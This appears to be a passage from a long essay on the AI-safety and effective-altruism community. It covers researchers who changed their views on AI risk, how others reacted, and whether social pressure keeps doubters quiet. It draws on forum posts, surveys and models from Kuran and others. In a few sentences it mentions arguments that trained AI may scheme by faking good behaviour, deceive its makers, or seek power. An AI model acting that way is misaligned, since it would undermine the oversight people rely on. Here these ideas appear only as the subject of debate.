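In the simplest case, only a belief changed. A mathematician and computer scientist who had once thought AI safety would be a good career wrote an EA Forum post about three errors behind that idea. The first was being misled by language. People trust a "self-driving" car as they would a cab driver, but if they called it "pre-driven", they would see it as a machine that follows its makers' rules and fails when the makers overlooked something. The writer had not found an argument for AI risk that stayed convincing when reworded this way.

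Another error was vanity. Mathematicians already have money, interesting work and respect, so the writer thought the one thing left for them to want was cosmic importance, which a campaign against extinction offers. The last error came from how people write numbers. They write the number of possible future lives as a power of ten but probabilities as percentages, so a probability with dozens of zeros after the decimal point looks absurd even when it might be right. The writer thought there was a good argument that AI safety work had less than a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of being effective.

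One post suggested that its readers believed in AI risk because the belief flattered them. Readers asked to see the detailed arguments, and one called it a great post, though they might well have taken offence. Another reader, who still thought AI safety was a top priority, pointed out that extinction would be terrible even without counting the enormous number of people who might otherwise live in the future.

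Quintin Pope was better known and much more combative. In 2022 he wrote about alignment on LessWrong, often with the researcher Alex Turner, so he presumably took the problem seriously. In 2023 he published a long list of objections to Eliezer Yudkowsky's case for doom. Later that year he and Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who had worked at FAR AI, argued in an essay that AI is easy to control and put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at roughly 1%. Belrose's earlier job is weak evidence of how worried she had been, so the change of view is easier to show for Pope.

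Pope and Belrose pointed out that engineers can read and adjust every connection in an artificial network, which nobody can do with a human brain. In 2024 they argued against the "counting argument", which holds that a trained AI is likely to be a schemer because far more possible goals would lead it to fake good behaviour than would make it truly well behaved. They replied that similar reasoning would predict that neural networks can't generalise from their training data, when in fact they do.

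Yudkowsky answered the 2023 objections by remarking on their length and asking which part was the strongest. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, replied in detail to the essay on control, arguing that future systems might work quite differently from the ones it described. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he appreciated the essay on counting arguments but thought it misunderstood his version. Some of these replies were curt, but they were about the arguments. Open Philanthropy had meanwhile given Pope one of two $50,000 first prizes in an essay contest about AI risk, for an attack on a popular analogy between AI training and human evolution. At least one LessWrong commenter cited Pope when explaining why they no longer thought AI was likely to deceive its makers and saw AI risk as less relevant than before.

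Turner had more to take back. A 2021 paper he led proved, under certain assumptions, that the best strategies for most goals tend to involve gaining power. Many people cited it as mathematical support for the fear that AI would seize control. He later concluded that it was weak evidence about real systems, because training doesn't produce perfectly optimal strategies and doesn't necessarily make a system want its reward. He wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting it. In a 2024 essay he argued that many of the usual arguments for AI catastrophe were wrong, though he still worried about people building AI agents and letting them pursue large projects on their own.

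According to Kreps's findings, such a reversal should look hypocritical, but readers mostly debated whether Turner had described the arguments correctly. He worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, and MATS, an important institution in the field, still trusted him to mentor newcomers. However, his original claim was a theorem rather than a moral stand, and mathematicians are supposed to say when they have proved less than people thought.

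In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help shape the character of its AI model, Claude. At Open Philanthropy he had written a long report on whether power-seeking AI threatens humanity's existence. He first estimated the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and later at more than 10%. When he announced the move, he still believed that AI had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and he wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He also discussed at length whether he should take the job.

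Elmore's rule about friendship has no exception for people as worried as he was. Still, his move does not seem to have caused a public quarrel anything like the one over Mechanize. Tetlock's results suggest it could have looked worse than an ordinary job change, because he had thought hard about the danger and then joined a company he believed was adding to it. But he presented it as a choice between two ways of preventing a disaster, and people tend to forgive long thought about such a choice.

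Ben Goertzel's earlier case is different because he was a dissenter rather than someone who lost a belief. He had been director of research at the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2010 he published an essay against what he called its "Scary Idea", that building human-level AI without a proof of safety would very probably end the human race. Nothing shows that he had ever accepted this idea, and he was trying to build such an AI himself while he worked there. The institute's supporters argued with him at length, and in 2012 its director, Luke Muehlhauser, published a long and friendly dialogue with him. This is roughly the response that the explanation based on a practical understanding predicts for someone who never hid his disagreement.

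### What separates the mild cases from the harsh one

The table adds two cases from the dispute over Mechanize to the four above.

| Person | What changed | New employer | Shared resources | Tone | Public reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum mathematician | Belief | None | None known | Self-critical | Friendly requests for more |
| Pope | Belief | None | Discussion on LessWrong | Combative | Long rebuttals and a $50,000 prize |
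| Turner | Belief in particular arguments | Google DeepMind, on safety | Training and mentors | Blunt | Technical debate |
| Carlsmith | Job | Anthropic | Years at a major funder | Anxious and detailed | No quarrel like the one over Mechanize |
| Jaime Sevilla | Belief | None | Epoch's grants | Candid about self-interest | Complaints about his motives |
| Besiroglu | Job | Mechanize | Epoch's grants and know-how | Upbeat | "Traitor", though others defended the founders |

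The purpose of the new job seems to matter more than the change of mind or the employer. Changing one's mind rarely caused much anger in these cases, and the employer doesn't explain much, since Turner and Besiroglu both ended up at Google DeepMind. But Turner and Carlsmith said they were going to make AI safer, while Besiroglu set out to automate the whole economy. Disloyalty still fits as an explanation if the rival is the effort to make AI more powerful, rather than any particular company. In that case, many members would see a safety researcher at Anthropic as still on their side, though Elmore would not.

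Readers objected mainly to Sevilla's selfish reason for wanting faster AI. Disloyalty can't explain their reaction, because he stayed where he was. *Redefining Loyalty* (2026), a paper about Republicans who voted for Kamala Harris, summarises earlier research on when groups reject deviant members, and one common trigger is behaviour that looks selfish. The reaction to Sevilla would probably have been milder if he had left out the word "selfishly". Tetlock's account also fits, since Sevilla seemed to be weighing his relatives against everyone else.

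The evidence that harsh reactions come from a broken practical understanding is weaker. Carlsmith worked for years at a funder with extensive knowledge of the whole field, and he took that knowledge to an AI company. If people mainly objected to leavers taking what they had learned with them, his move should have worried them at least as much as Besiroglu's. They may have trusted him to use the knowledge well, but that would again be a judgment about his purpose.

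Tone made less difference than one might expect. Pope was far ruder about the community's ideas than Besiroglu was, yet a safety funder gave Pope a prize. But Pope was writing for people who enjoy arguments. Where people replied may also explain part of the difference in harshness. Elmore insulted Besiroglu on X, where anger spreads easily, while most of the mild replies, including the first ones to Mechanize, appeared on LessWrong and the EA Forum, where moderators and voting discourage insults.

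Six cases can't establish a rule, and these six are unrepresentative. Each is known because somebody wrote about it in public, and most of the people involved were confident writers with other work available. A junior researcher whose friends stopped inviting her to dinner after she took a job at OpenAI would not appear in the table, and the number of such cases is unknown. The public replies also leave out what readers thought but did not post.

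A better test would not be hard to run. Researchers could describe an imaginary colleague to a few hundred members of the community and vary one detail at a time, as Travaglino and colleagues did. The details could include whether she quits or goes to an AI company, whether she gives her mother's illness or her salary as the reason, and whether she trained on a safety grant or at her own expense. Researchers could then ask the members whether they would still recommend her for a job and whether they would still invite her to dinner.

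## Do these costs keep doubters quiet?

The idea that fear silences doubters combines three claims: doubters expect a penalty for speaking, the penalty is real, and expecting it changes what they say. One of these claims can be true when another is false. A researcher who wrongly believes her friends would drop her may keep as quiet as one who is right, and someone who expects a hostile reply may publish anyway. Only the third claim is about self-censorship, which means keeping a view to oneself for fear of how others will react.

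Nearly all the direct evidence is testimony, and most of it comes from people who did eventually speak.

### What doubters expect

The strongest claim that doubters hide their views comes from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who writes long criticisms of the case for AI catastrophe on the EA Forum. When members discussed a complaint that people who fear AI tone down their warnings to sound respectable, titotal replied that skeptics tone down their doubts too. titotal described "massive social pressure" in EA to take the arguments for doom seriously, and said it was not uncommon for someone who "secretly suspects it's all a load of nonsense" to say something diplomatic about a worrying chance of disaster.

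titotal is plainly not one of the silent. The claim is about what other people secretly think, and titotal didn't say how many had admitted it. A well-known sceptic may hear more private doubts than other members do, which would make titotal better informed about doubters but also likely to overestimate how many there are.

Another sceptic in the thread, however, did not feel massive pressure or think the community had unfairly maligned or censored sceptical views much. This writer was more disappointed that people had largely ignored the arguments. The writer was very probably Matthew Barnett, since the reply combines doubts about the "treacherous turn" with a willingness to accept more risk for faster progress and little concern about humans losing control, all positions that Barnett defended on the forum. The reply presumably predates the launch of Mechanize, because Barnett did complain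 of being maligned after that.

A third member pointed out that this sceptic's estimate of the risk was close to the community's median, whereas titotal and another critic, Vasco Grilo, thought extinction about as likely as being killed by lightning. Grilo confirmed this, putting the chance over the next ten years at about one in a million. The sceptic answered that unusual values and reasons should count as much as an unusual number. Perhaps they should, but people may find it easier to tolerate a colleague who reaches a familiar estimate for unusual reasons than one who puts the risk near zero. The sceptic's experience is therefore weak evidence about how the second would be treated.

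Someone else observed that titotal and the people who fear AI could both be right. If most people in a room want a minimum wage of $15, those who want $0 and those who want $40 will both feel pressure to moderate what they say. Such pressure therefore doesn't show that a group is unusually intolerant.

Even William MacAskill, who helped to found EA, wrote that he had felt what seemed like social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of AI risk. He disliked it, and worried that he would have had very different views in a different social environment. He thought some of this was hard to avoid in a group trying both to find the truth and to change the world. To a person who thinks the end is near, someone who disagrees is at best useless and at worst spreading misinformation. But he also said that most researchers at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre with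 close ties to EA, were "pretty sceptical" of existential risk from AI. A doubter would therefore have had plenty of company in at least one respected workplace near the centre of the movement.

Other people fear losing their funding. Senior scholars warned Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp about losing EA money, but when the two asked for evidence, they found none of it convincing. Cremer's own dealings with people at Open Philanthropy suggested that the warning was wrong. Even so, a junior colleague who heard it from established academics would have had good reason to be careful. A fear like this can spread through a small field without any funder punishing anyone.

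Evan Gaensbauer (2022) made a broader complaint in *The Culture of Fear in Effective Altruism Is Much Worse than Commonly Recognized*. After a decade in the movement, he said fear was the only thing stopping him from writing many articles about how to improve it. He had asked a friend to imagine telling someone at an EA organisation that most of its work could not be improved, that a fifth could be tweaked, and that the reasons for the remaining fifth were unclear. The friend thought a person might "get away with that, but it would be hard".

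Several readers were baffled. One had never encountered anything like what Gaensbauer described, and others had seen critics earn respect. One offered to bet $10 that his articles would not end up with negative scores, unless the arguments were bad. Another asked what "hard" meant. It could mean that an organisation probably wouldn't change its policy, or that its staff would quietly deny the critic future work, which is far worse. Gaensbauer gave no examples that would show which he meant. About a year later he wrote that events had vindicated him, citing the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major EA donor, and the people who had spoken up since. But he was writing about criticism of organisations, and someone afraid to criticise a charity's strategy may have no doubts about AI risk.

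The testimony shows that some people expect a penalty, but nobody knows whether they are a twentieth of the community or half of it.

### Is the penalty as bad as they expect?

Doubters who publish on the forum often do well there. In April 2024, a year before Mechanize, Barnett listed the main reasons he was more optimistic about AI than most effective altruists and less inclined to support heavy regulation. The post, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread he had started in 2020, scored +134 in readers' votes. At the end of 2024, JWS, in *JWS's Shortform*, named Barnett and Grilo among the forum posters of the year, praising Grilo for his sincerity and thoroughness. Praising a sceptic on the forum takes little commitment, though, and someone who upvotes a sceptic's essay may still prefer to hire people who are worried about AI risk.

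A less obvious penalty is the extra work critics must do to be heard. Replying to Gaensbauer, Matthew Dahlhausen said that he had met apathy more often than hostility, and thought it just as damaging. He wrote that a critic who doesn't share an organisation's outlook faces "an enormous burden of proof" even to get its attention, while someone who does share it can find an eager audience with a few confident sentences. He compared the critic to a person who walks into a church and tries to convert the priest. The effort may discourage critics from trying repeatedly.

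In another discussion, a member said that an effective altruist could announce "I'm a utilitarian" without any trouble, but anyone who denied being one had to explain why. This member had never studied philosophy and found it frightening to give that explanation in front of "a room full of people with philosophy degrees".

Neither of them was writing about AI, but the same thing could easily happen in the debate over AI risk. A believer can cite many books and papers, while a doubter who just finds the whole chain of reasoning too speculative has to read them first, and may then have to answer a specialist on every point. Some of this is reasonable, since people in any field expect more of those who reject its main conclusions. But a busy or unconfident doubter still has a reason to say nothing, even if every listener would be kind.

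Some evidence from science suggests that people overestimate the damage from admitting a mistake. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (2015), the psychologists Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg gave 281 published scientists a scenario in which other researchers tried to repeat a finding and failed. The scientists expected this to harm their own reputations more than their colleagues' answers suggested it would. They also judged that admitting the error would do less harm than refusing to.

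That is encouraging for a safety researcher who fears she would look foolish. But the scientists were responding to a scenario, and people may be less generous in practice than they imagine. The error was also limited to one finding, so admitting it left everyone else's work intact. Alex Turner is a closer parallel in AI safety. He publicly disavowed much of what people had concluded from his theorem about power-seeking, and he kept his standing in the field. Colleagues might be much less forgiving of a researcher who announced that the field's main fear was baseless.

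*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* found that community members predicted one another's views badly, which is another reason doubters may misjudge their audience.

The visible penalties for openly disagreeing about AI risk are mostly mild. Doubters face long rebuttals, little attention and a lot of preparatory work. Mechanize's founders were treated more harshly, but that came after they changed jobs. Much less is publicly known about penalties in hiring and grants, which would leave few traces.

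### A doubter who avoided deciding

The most detailed account of someone holding back comes from Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen, the Finnish data scientist who asked her friends whether they would stay friends with her if she decided AI safety was unimportant. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, she describes how, for several years, she avoided working out whether it was important.

At first she spoke freely. In 2019, after giving up on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, she announced at an EA meetup that she would worry about people misusing AI, such as in military drones, rather than about futuristic machines. She doesn't think anyone questioned it. She was barely involved in EA then, and had more machine learning experience than the students who might have argued with her.

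As she became more attached to the group, she found ways to avoid having an opinion. She began saying that she didn't know enough, which was true, but she could have fixed that by reading. Then she decided that she wasn't talented enough to work on AI risk, so it hardly mattered whether the risk was real. She took a podcast from 80,000 Hours as confirmation, because she understood it to mean that the work required a PhD from a particular group at a top university. A computer science student in her circle heard the same passage and concluded that a motivated person didn't need a PhD.

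Later she caught herself thinking that AI risk was overhyped but that a catastrophic pandemic seemed quite likely. It alarmed her that she believed only in the dangers she knew nothing about. She wondered whether some biologists privately doubted the pandemic threat and kept quiet about it, as she was inclined to do with AI risk. Her statement, "I don't really want to tell anyone I don't believe in AI risk", is about as direct an admission of self-censorship as the public record contains.

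Fear was only part of the reason. She couldn't work out why other people believed in the risk, which made it hard to argue with them. When she asked at a career club why people thought safe AI was even possible, a friend took her to mean that AI would destroy humanity within decades and nothing could be done. She didn't think that, but she didn't know how to explain what she did think. The next day she texted the friend that her feeling was something like "I wish you knew I'm scared", though she couldn't say of what.

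While writing the post, she realised she hadn't wanted to make up her mind because she was afraid of concluding that AI risk didn't matter. The consequences she expected were affecting her thinking as well as her speech. An anonymous survey would probably have recorded her as undecided, and she would have been answering honestly. Even a survey that reveals opinions people hide from others can't reveal the ones they have avoided forming.

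Hyvärinen's story is only one case, but it fits what Helen Toner said about involvement in EA. Hyvärinen found it easy to voice doubts when she had little to lose, and harder as she made friends there. But she also learned more about AI risk over the same years, so some of her new caution may have come from discovering how many arguments she would have to answer.

### Pressure to accept particular arguments

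Nuño Sempere (2023), a forecaster with the group Samotsvety, described a more intellectual kind of pressure. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 10%, but he was uneasy about people who put it at 80% or more.

One dispute was about the method in Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, which had estimated the risk by splitting it into steps and multiplying their probabilities. If disaster requires six things to happen, each with a 70% chance given the ones before, the chance of all six is only about 12%. Nate Soares, a leading believer in doom, argued that this method is biased towards low answers, partly because there may be many routes to disaster and an analyst can easily underestimate each step. Sempere thought Soares might be right, but that the answer might also be low because several separate things really do have to go wrong. He wanted to give some weight to each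 possibility. He felt that the social pressure in his circle was to accept that Soares had dealt with the matter.

Rob Bensinger, who worked with Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thanked Sempere for writing the post and suggested that his circle might be conflating several claims. A person can find Soares's argument convincing, and hold a high estimate because of it, without thinking it has refuted the other side. The distinction is sensible, and some of what Sempere heard as pressure may have been friends stating their own opinions too briefly. There is still pressure, though, because a guest with doubts who hears everyone at dinner say "Soares addressed that" has to reopen a question the others treat as closed, whatever they meant.

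Sempere also noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI. He suspected that leading figures there treat short timelines and high estimates of the risk as the rational view, which rewards people for being persuaded. He was especially troubled by a rationality camp he had taken part in, where he thought that cutting young people off from their normal lives had made them more receptive to strange ideas, true or false. An instructor told him that the camp had since separated from its original organiser and tried to fix this. The Bay Area pattern also has more innocent explanations, since people who are already becoming worried are more likely to move there, and those who arrive meet researchers who can answer their objections.

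Responding to the suggestion that he favoured faster AI because he stood to profit, Barnett said that people in general are "influenced far more by peer effects" than by money. His own history shows that a confident person can resist those effects for years. It also suggests why they are hard to detect. Someone who comes to agree with her friends no longer has any disagreement to hide, so she will report no pressure and sincerely believe, perhaps correctly, that the arguments convinced her.

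### Attempts to measure what people won't say

In September 2019, a member of the EA Forum invited readers to anonymously submit opinions they would be reluctant to express in front of their peers. Readers submitted more than a hundred answers. The organiser published them without analysis, hoping someone else would analyse them.

Readers mostly picked out answers about subjects other than AI. People wrote that EA should evaluate reducing abortions, that chickens don't really matter, that they were sceptical of polyamory, or that the Centre for Effective Altruism had done more harm than good. One reader said many of the views seemed widely held, at least among effective altruists in London. Another saw very similar wording in several entries and suspected some people had answered more than once, which the instructions did not forbid.

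The sharpest critic thought the whole exercise was a mistake. The critic argued that members already discussed most of these opinions openly, and that people in EA lose respect for someone over bad arguments rather than odd conclusions. Meanwhile, the form had encouraged strangers to post offensive remarks under the movement's name. The critic's colleagues had passed it around at work, and the critic feared it would seriously damage EA's reputation there. A defender replied that if a hundred people say they feel unable to voice something, that is good evidence that they do feel this way, and that members who don't feel the pressure are badly placed to judge which fears are real.

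The defender was right on that narrow point. But the poll attracted only people who had something to confess, so it can't show how common the feeling was. An anonymous entry also doesn't show what its writer thought would happen if they signed it. The poll took place years before most of the public arguments about AI described here.

In a newer attempt, the Institute for Classical Dialogue posted a call in 2026, headed "Prestige Tax", for junior people at AI safety organisations to fill in a four-minute survey about what they keep from senior colleagues and why. It does not appear to have published any results. The survey covers technical disagreements, basic questions and criticisms of the organisation, so a high rate of withholding could mean mainly that new staff are embarrassed to ask basic questions. The institute also said in the invitation that silence was probably a significant problem,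 which would tend to attract respondents who agreed.

To show that the problem is common elsewhere, the call cited a 2003 study by Frances Milliken and two colleagues in which 85% of employees had withheld something important from a boss. The researchers interviewed 40 people, and 85% could recall at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise a concern, as most people who have had a job probably could.

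The economist Luca Braghieri used a much better design in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (2024). He asked American college students sensitive political and social questions, randomly choosing which students would answer publicly and which could expect their answers to stay private. The two groups' average answers differed, which shows that having an audience affected what students said. The public answers were also less informative about what students really thought, and other students only partly allowed for this when interpreting those answers.

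Braghieri's experiment shows that concern for one's image can change what educated young people say, even without a threat to their jobs or homes. How far this carries over to AI risk is uncertain. The students were answering questions on which a wrong answer can make a person look bigoted, which a low estimate of AI risk does not do. Rationalists also admire people who defend unpopular conclusions, which could even lead some members to exaggerate their disagreements in public. But safety researchers have more at stake than most students answering a questionnaire, because their audience includes possible employers and referees. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison in the AI risk community.

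### Other reasons to say nothing

People who change their minds also keep quiet when they have little to fear. The Loss-of-Confidence Project invited psychologists to explain publicly why they no longer believed one of their own published findings. Its report, *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer and colleagues, 2021), contains 13 such statements. In an accompanying survey of about 300 researchers from various fields, 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and most of them had not said so publicly. Some worried about how people would react. Others weren't certain enough that the finding was wrong, or thought too few people had noticed it to make a correction worthwhile.

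A person whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe has drifted from 20% to 3% might reason in much the same way. She isn't sure, she may drift back next month, and nobody has asked. One forum member with a very low estimate wrote, "I don't have anything terribly interesting to say about why I'm skeptical". The member's reasons were that prediction is hard, that very specific forecasts are usually wrong, and that the case for AI risk had not seemed rigorous enough to overcome this. It would be hard to write a long essay about those reasons, and it would persuade few people who had already heard them.

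Many doubters simply lose interest. One of Sempere's fellow forecasters pointed out that someone whose first reaction to AI risk is that the chance must be below one in a million probably won't spend years as a dissident in the field. As a result, thousands of hours go into improving the case for worry and far fewer into the case against it. A sceptic who is pressed for reasons on the spot will then tend to lose the argument, even if years of work could have made the sceptical case much stronger. This can happen without anyone being afraid to speak. Toner described people fading away from EA without explaining why, and some of them may just have been bored.

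Exhaustion also keeps doubters quiet. titotal and Grilo have kept arguing for years, but most people don't enjoy repeating the same dispute at parties, particularly with friends who suggest more reading each time. A doubter may stop because she has already said what she thinks and it made no difference.

Most members who never express serious doubts about AI risk probably don't have them. People who take a job in AI safety, often for less money than they could earn elsewhere, have usually thought about the danger and decided it is real. Their failure to argue the opposite is no more suspicious than a cardiologist's failure to argue that smoking is harmless.

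A person's reasons for staying quiet can also change over time. A researcher might say nothing in her first year of doubt because she is unsure, and in her second because her grant is up for renewal. By the third, she may be working on something else, where the subject rarely comes up.

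## How far could silence distort what the community appears to believe?

Anyone who judges a community's opinion by what its members say can miss doubters who stay but hide their views, and doubters who leave and are no longer counted as members. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for publicly stating a view other than one's private view because of social pressure. Rationalists use *evaporative cooling* for the process by which a group's average view becomes more extreme because its doubters leave.

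A doubter who would lose her friends and her job by leaving the community has a reason to stay and say nothing. If she would lose little, she is more likely to leave. An anonymous survey can pick up the doubts of people who stayed, but it misses those who left unless the researchers seek out former members.

### An invented community of 1,000

Suppose a community has 1,000 members, and 300 of them doubt that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. If a fifth of the doubters and three-fifths of the 700 believers state their views in public, 60 of the 480 people who speak are doubters. A newcomer who read everything they said would conclude that 12.5% of members were doubters, when the true figure is 30%.

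If half the outspoken doubters and half the quiet ones left, an anonymous survey of the remaining 850 members would find 150 doubters, or about 18%. Of the 450 members speaking publicly, 30 would express doubt, or about 7%. The survey would describe the current members accurately and correct much of the false impression given by public statements. It would still mislead anyone who took it to represent the views of everyone who had joined and thought about the question.

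| Situation | Doubters in an anonymous survey | Doubters among public voices |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of doubters speak | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 60 of 480 (12.5%) |
| The same, after half the doubters leave | 150 of 850 (18%) | 30 of 450 (7%) |
| Nobody leaves and four-fifths of doubters speak | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 240 of 660 (36%) |

The last row shows the opposite bias, which could arise on a forum where people with complaints post and contented members don't.

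It also matters which doubters leave. If all 150 leavers had been quiet, the public share would have stayed at 12.5%. If they had included all 60 outspoken doubters, a newcomer would have found no public doubters, though 150 doubters remained.

In all these cases, the ratio of doubters to believers among those who speak is their ratio in the whole community multiplied by the ratio of their rates of speaking. In the first case, 300 to 700 times one-third gives 1 to 7, so one speaker in eight is a doubter. Silence distorts the picture only if one side speaks at a lower rate than the other. If a tenth of each side spoke, doubters would still make up 30% of the speakers.

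The rule also shows roughly how much silence would hide a majority. If 600 of the 1,000 members were doubters and still only one in eight of those who spoke expressed doubt, about 6% of doubters would be speaking, compared with 60% of believers. That is hard to reconcile with the EA Forum, where sceptical posts about AI often score well. A hidden minority two or three times as large as the visible one is much more plausible. But nobody has measured either rate of speaking in the AI risk community, so the real distortion could be large, small or in the opposite direction.

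### Kuran's model of sudden shifts

Preference falsification is common and often harmless. A New Republic review of Kuran's book on the subject gives the example of a guest who praises the food at an employer's party regardless of how it tasted. Kuran was more interested in why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but 16 months later his monarchy had fallen. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who would soon replace him, was privately telling associates that the Shah would survive.

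*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) explains such surprises with a model in which everyone must publicly support either the government or the opposition. Each person weighs reputation and integrity when choosing a side. The larger side offers more reputational benefit because its supporters have more company and approval to give one another. Integrity matters because people feel discomfort when they misrepresent themselves, and this discomfort grows with the distance between what a person says and what she privately wants. She ignores her own effect on the outcome because one voice makes almost no difference to it.

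Each person therefore has a threshold, which is how large the opposition must be before they will join it. The more they dislike the government, the lower their threshold. The situation is stable when the number of people expected to join the opposition leads exactly that many to join.

In one of Kuran's examples, nobody opposes the government in public, and this is stable because anyone who spoke up would be alone. If people came to expect slightly more than 20% to join the opposition, those who most wanted change would switch sides. The next most discontented would then follow, until everyone had switched. If people expected slightly less than 20%, the movement would shrink back to nothing. In another example, the tipping point is 50%, and the opposition ends up with 80%. In a third, too few people want change for any shift in expectations to start a revolution. Beforehand, all three countries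 would look equally calm to an observer.

A very small difference in one person's willingness to speak can decide how many others do. Suppose ten people at a safety organisation privately doubt the risk. The first will speak regardless, the second will speak once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on, until all ten have spoken. If the second person instead waits for two others, only the first ever speaks, though all ten hold the same private opinion in both cases. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made this point in 1978 with an imaginary crowd of 100 people.

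Kuran's model doesn't fit the AI risk community exactly. For simplicity, he assumed that nobody finds it worthwhile to stay neutral, but a safety researcher can easily say nothing. In the invented community, 240 doubters kept quiet. If half of them had claimed to believe, open doubters would have been 60 of 600 voices, or 10% instead of 12.5%. Pretence would make the distortion somewhat worse, but silence accounts for most of it.

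A bigger problem is that the model can explain almost any absence of open dissent. A community with many hidden doubters looks the same from outside as one with none, so silence is not evidence of secret dissent. Kuran later applied the idea to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never*, arguing that people who hid their dislike of communist governments had misled everyone, themselves included, about the chances of an uprising. Both applications start from revolutions that did happen. In *When do institutions suddenly collapse?*, Lustick and Miodownik used computer simulations to test whether Kuran's account can explain why cascades are possible but rare.

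The model can be roughly checked against the AI risk community. If the community were close to a tipping point, a respected member who admitted to doubts should have quickly led others to admit theirs. Matthew Barnett, Alex Turner and Jaime Sevilla have all publicly rejected or scaled back important parts of the case for alarm. After Sevilla did so, one forum member reported going through the same change, but there was no visible rush to follow. Either the community has few hidden doubters, or most of them would speak only after many more people had.

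### What happens when doubters leave

Some groups seem to believe more strongly after an embarrassing failure. The usual explanation was that members who have given up a great deal for a belief cannot bear to admit they were wrong. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007), the essay that gave evaporative cooling its name, suggested that the group's membership might change instead. Letting the fastest atoms escape from a cloud lowers the average energy of those left behind. Similarly, a failed prophecy may drive out members who were already sceptical, leaving the rest to argue only with one another. The average strength of belief then rises even if nobody becomes more fervent.

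In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a few members of a mailing list about transforming humanity through technology insulted every libertarian. Most of the libertarians quit, and the list moved sharply to the left. In another, followers of the novelist Ayn Rand learned of her affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden. Many broke away with him, and those who stayed with Rand were reportedly the most devoted.

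Another example, from the 1956 book *When Prophecy Fails*, has since lost much of its value. The book reported that a small group near Chicago, which expected flying saucers to rescue its members from a flood, held on to its beliefs and began recruiting after the saucers failed to arrive. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used newly opened archives to show that the group had been recruiting well before the prophecy failed, that it broke up soon afterwards, and that its leader took back the prophecy. Kelly also pointed out that groups that survive a failure are easier to study than groups that vanish, so the literature makes survival look more common than it is.

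That correction weakens the claim that failure tends to leave a group more fanatical, but removing doubters still raises the average belief of those who remain, as a matter of arithmetic. Whether the remaining members then become more certain themselves is a separate question. *Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2007) argues that people don't allow enough for how unrepresentative the group around them is, or for statements that others make to win approval. If that is right, believers who stay will give too much weight to the agreement around them, whether doubters have left or are only being polite.

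Yudkowsky advised groups to tolerate dissenters well past the point where throwing them out seems justified. He thought an articulate person who disagrees with everything helps a group, because milder critics no longer stand out. In Kuran's terms, the loud critic makes it easier for everyone with a higher threshold to speak up. Regular sceptics such as titotal and Vasco Grilo may do this on the EA Forum.

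Nobody has shown how much evaporative cooling has happened in the AI risk community. To measure it, researchers would have to find people who left and ask what they believed at the time, perhaps starting from old lists of fellows and grantees.

### What members think other members think

*Pluralistic ignorance* occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most other members privately think. In early 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, ran two relevant surveys. It recruited about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers, mostly through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and promised $40 to charity for each eligible response. Participants first rated statements on a five-point scale based on their own opinions, and later rated the same statements based on what they predicted their community as a whole believed.

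*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that the researchers were good at predicting which lines of research their colleagues found promising, but misjudged their views on several broader questions. They expected colleagues to see safety and capabilities work as incompatible, but opinion leaned fairly strongly the other way. They thought most researchers expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) within five years, but most did not. They also underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment before such AI arrived.

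In each case the researchers thought their community was more alarmed, or stricter, than its members' answers showed. Someone considering a job at an AI company might therefore expect more disapproval than she would meet. But colleagues who think the two kinds of work are compatible don't necessarily approve of every job that makes AI more powerful. More than 60% of the same researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

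The effective altruists, who did no technical alignment work, also seemed to misjudge one another. They predicted an average rating of 4.43 out of 5 for how promising it was to work on AI and other existential risks, but the actual average was 3.84. They also expected more than 40% to agree that EA should focus mainly on longtermist causes, which aim to improve the very long-term future, but only about a quarter did. AE Studio first described effective altruists as "lukewarm" about longtermism.

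### David Moss's objections

David Moss, who works on the EA Survey at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, thought the company had drawn the wrong conclusion. His data came from much larger samples, including more than 500 employees of EA organisations. These employees gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority, and the more involved someone was in EA, the more they tended to favour such causes. He concluded that the community was divided, with one camp concerned mainly about the long-term future and another about present-day poverty and animals.

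He also objected to the questions. "Promising" might suggest a young cause that deserves attention, and respondents could call every cause promising. The EA Survey instead asked how resources should be divided. Someone might personally favour work on AI and still think EA as a whole should support a mix of causes.

AE Studio replied that its sample was also highly engaged, since everyone in it spent more than five hours a week on a cause, and that the answers had one broad peak, with no split into two camps. But it dropped "lukewarm" from the heading, which now describes effective altruists as "not collectively aligned" about longtermism.

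Moss's objection matters even more for the respondents' predictions than for their views. AE Studio's respondents guessed that effective altruists would put AI risk at or near the top. If Moss's samples are closer to the truth, that guess was right, and it looked wrong only because it was compared with the views of an unusual group of 250 people. The survey is therefore weak evidence that effective altruists misjudge one another's views on AI. Moss's figures don't affect the results for alignment researchers, but those come from only 125 people.

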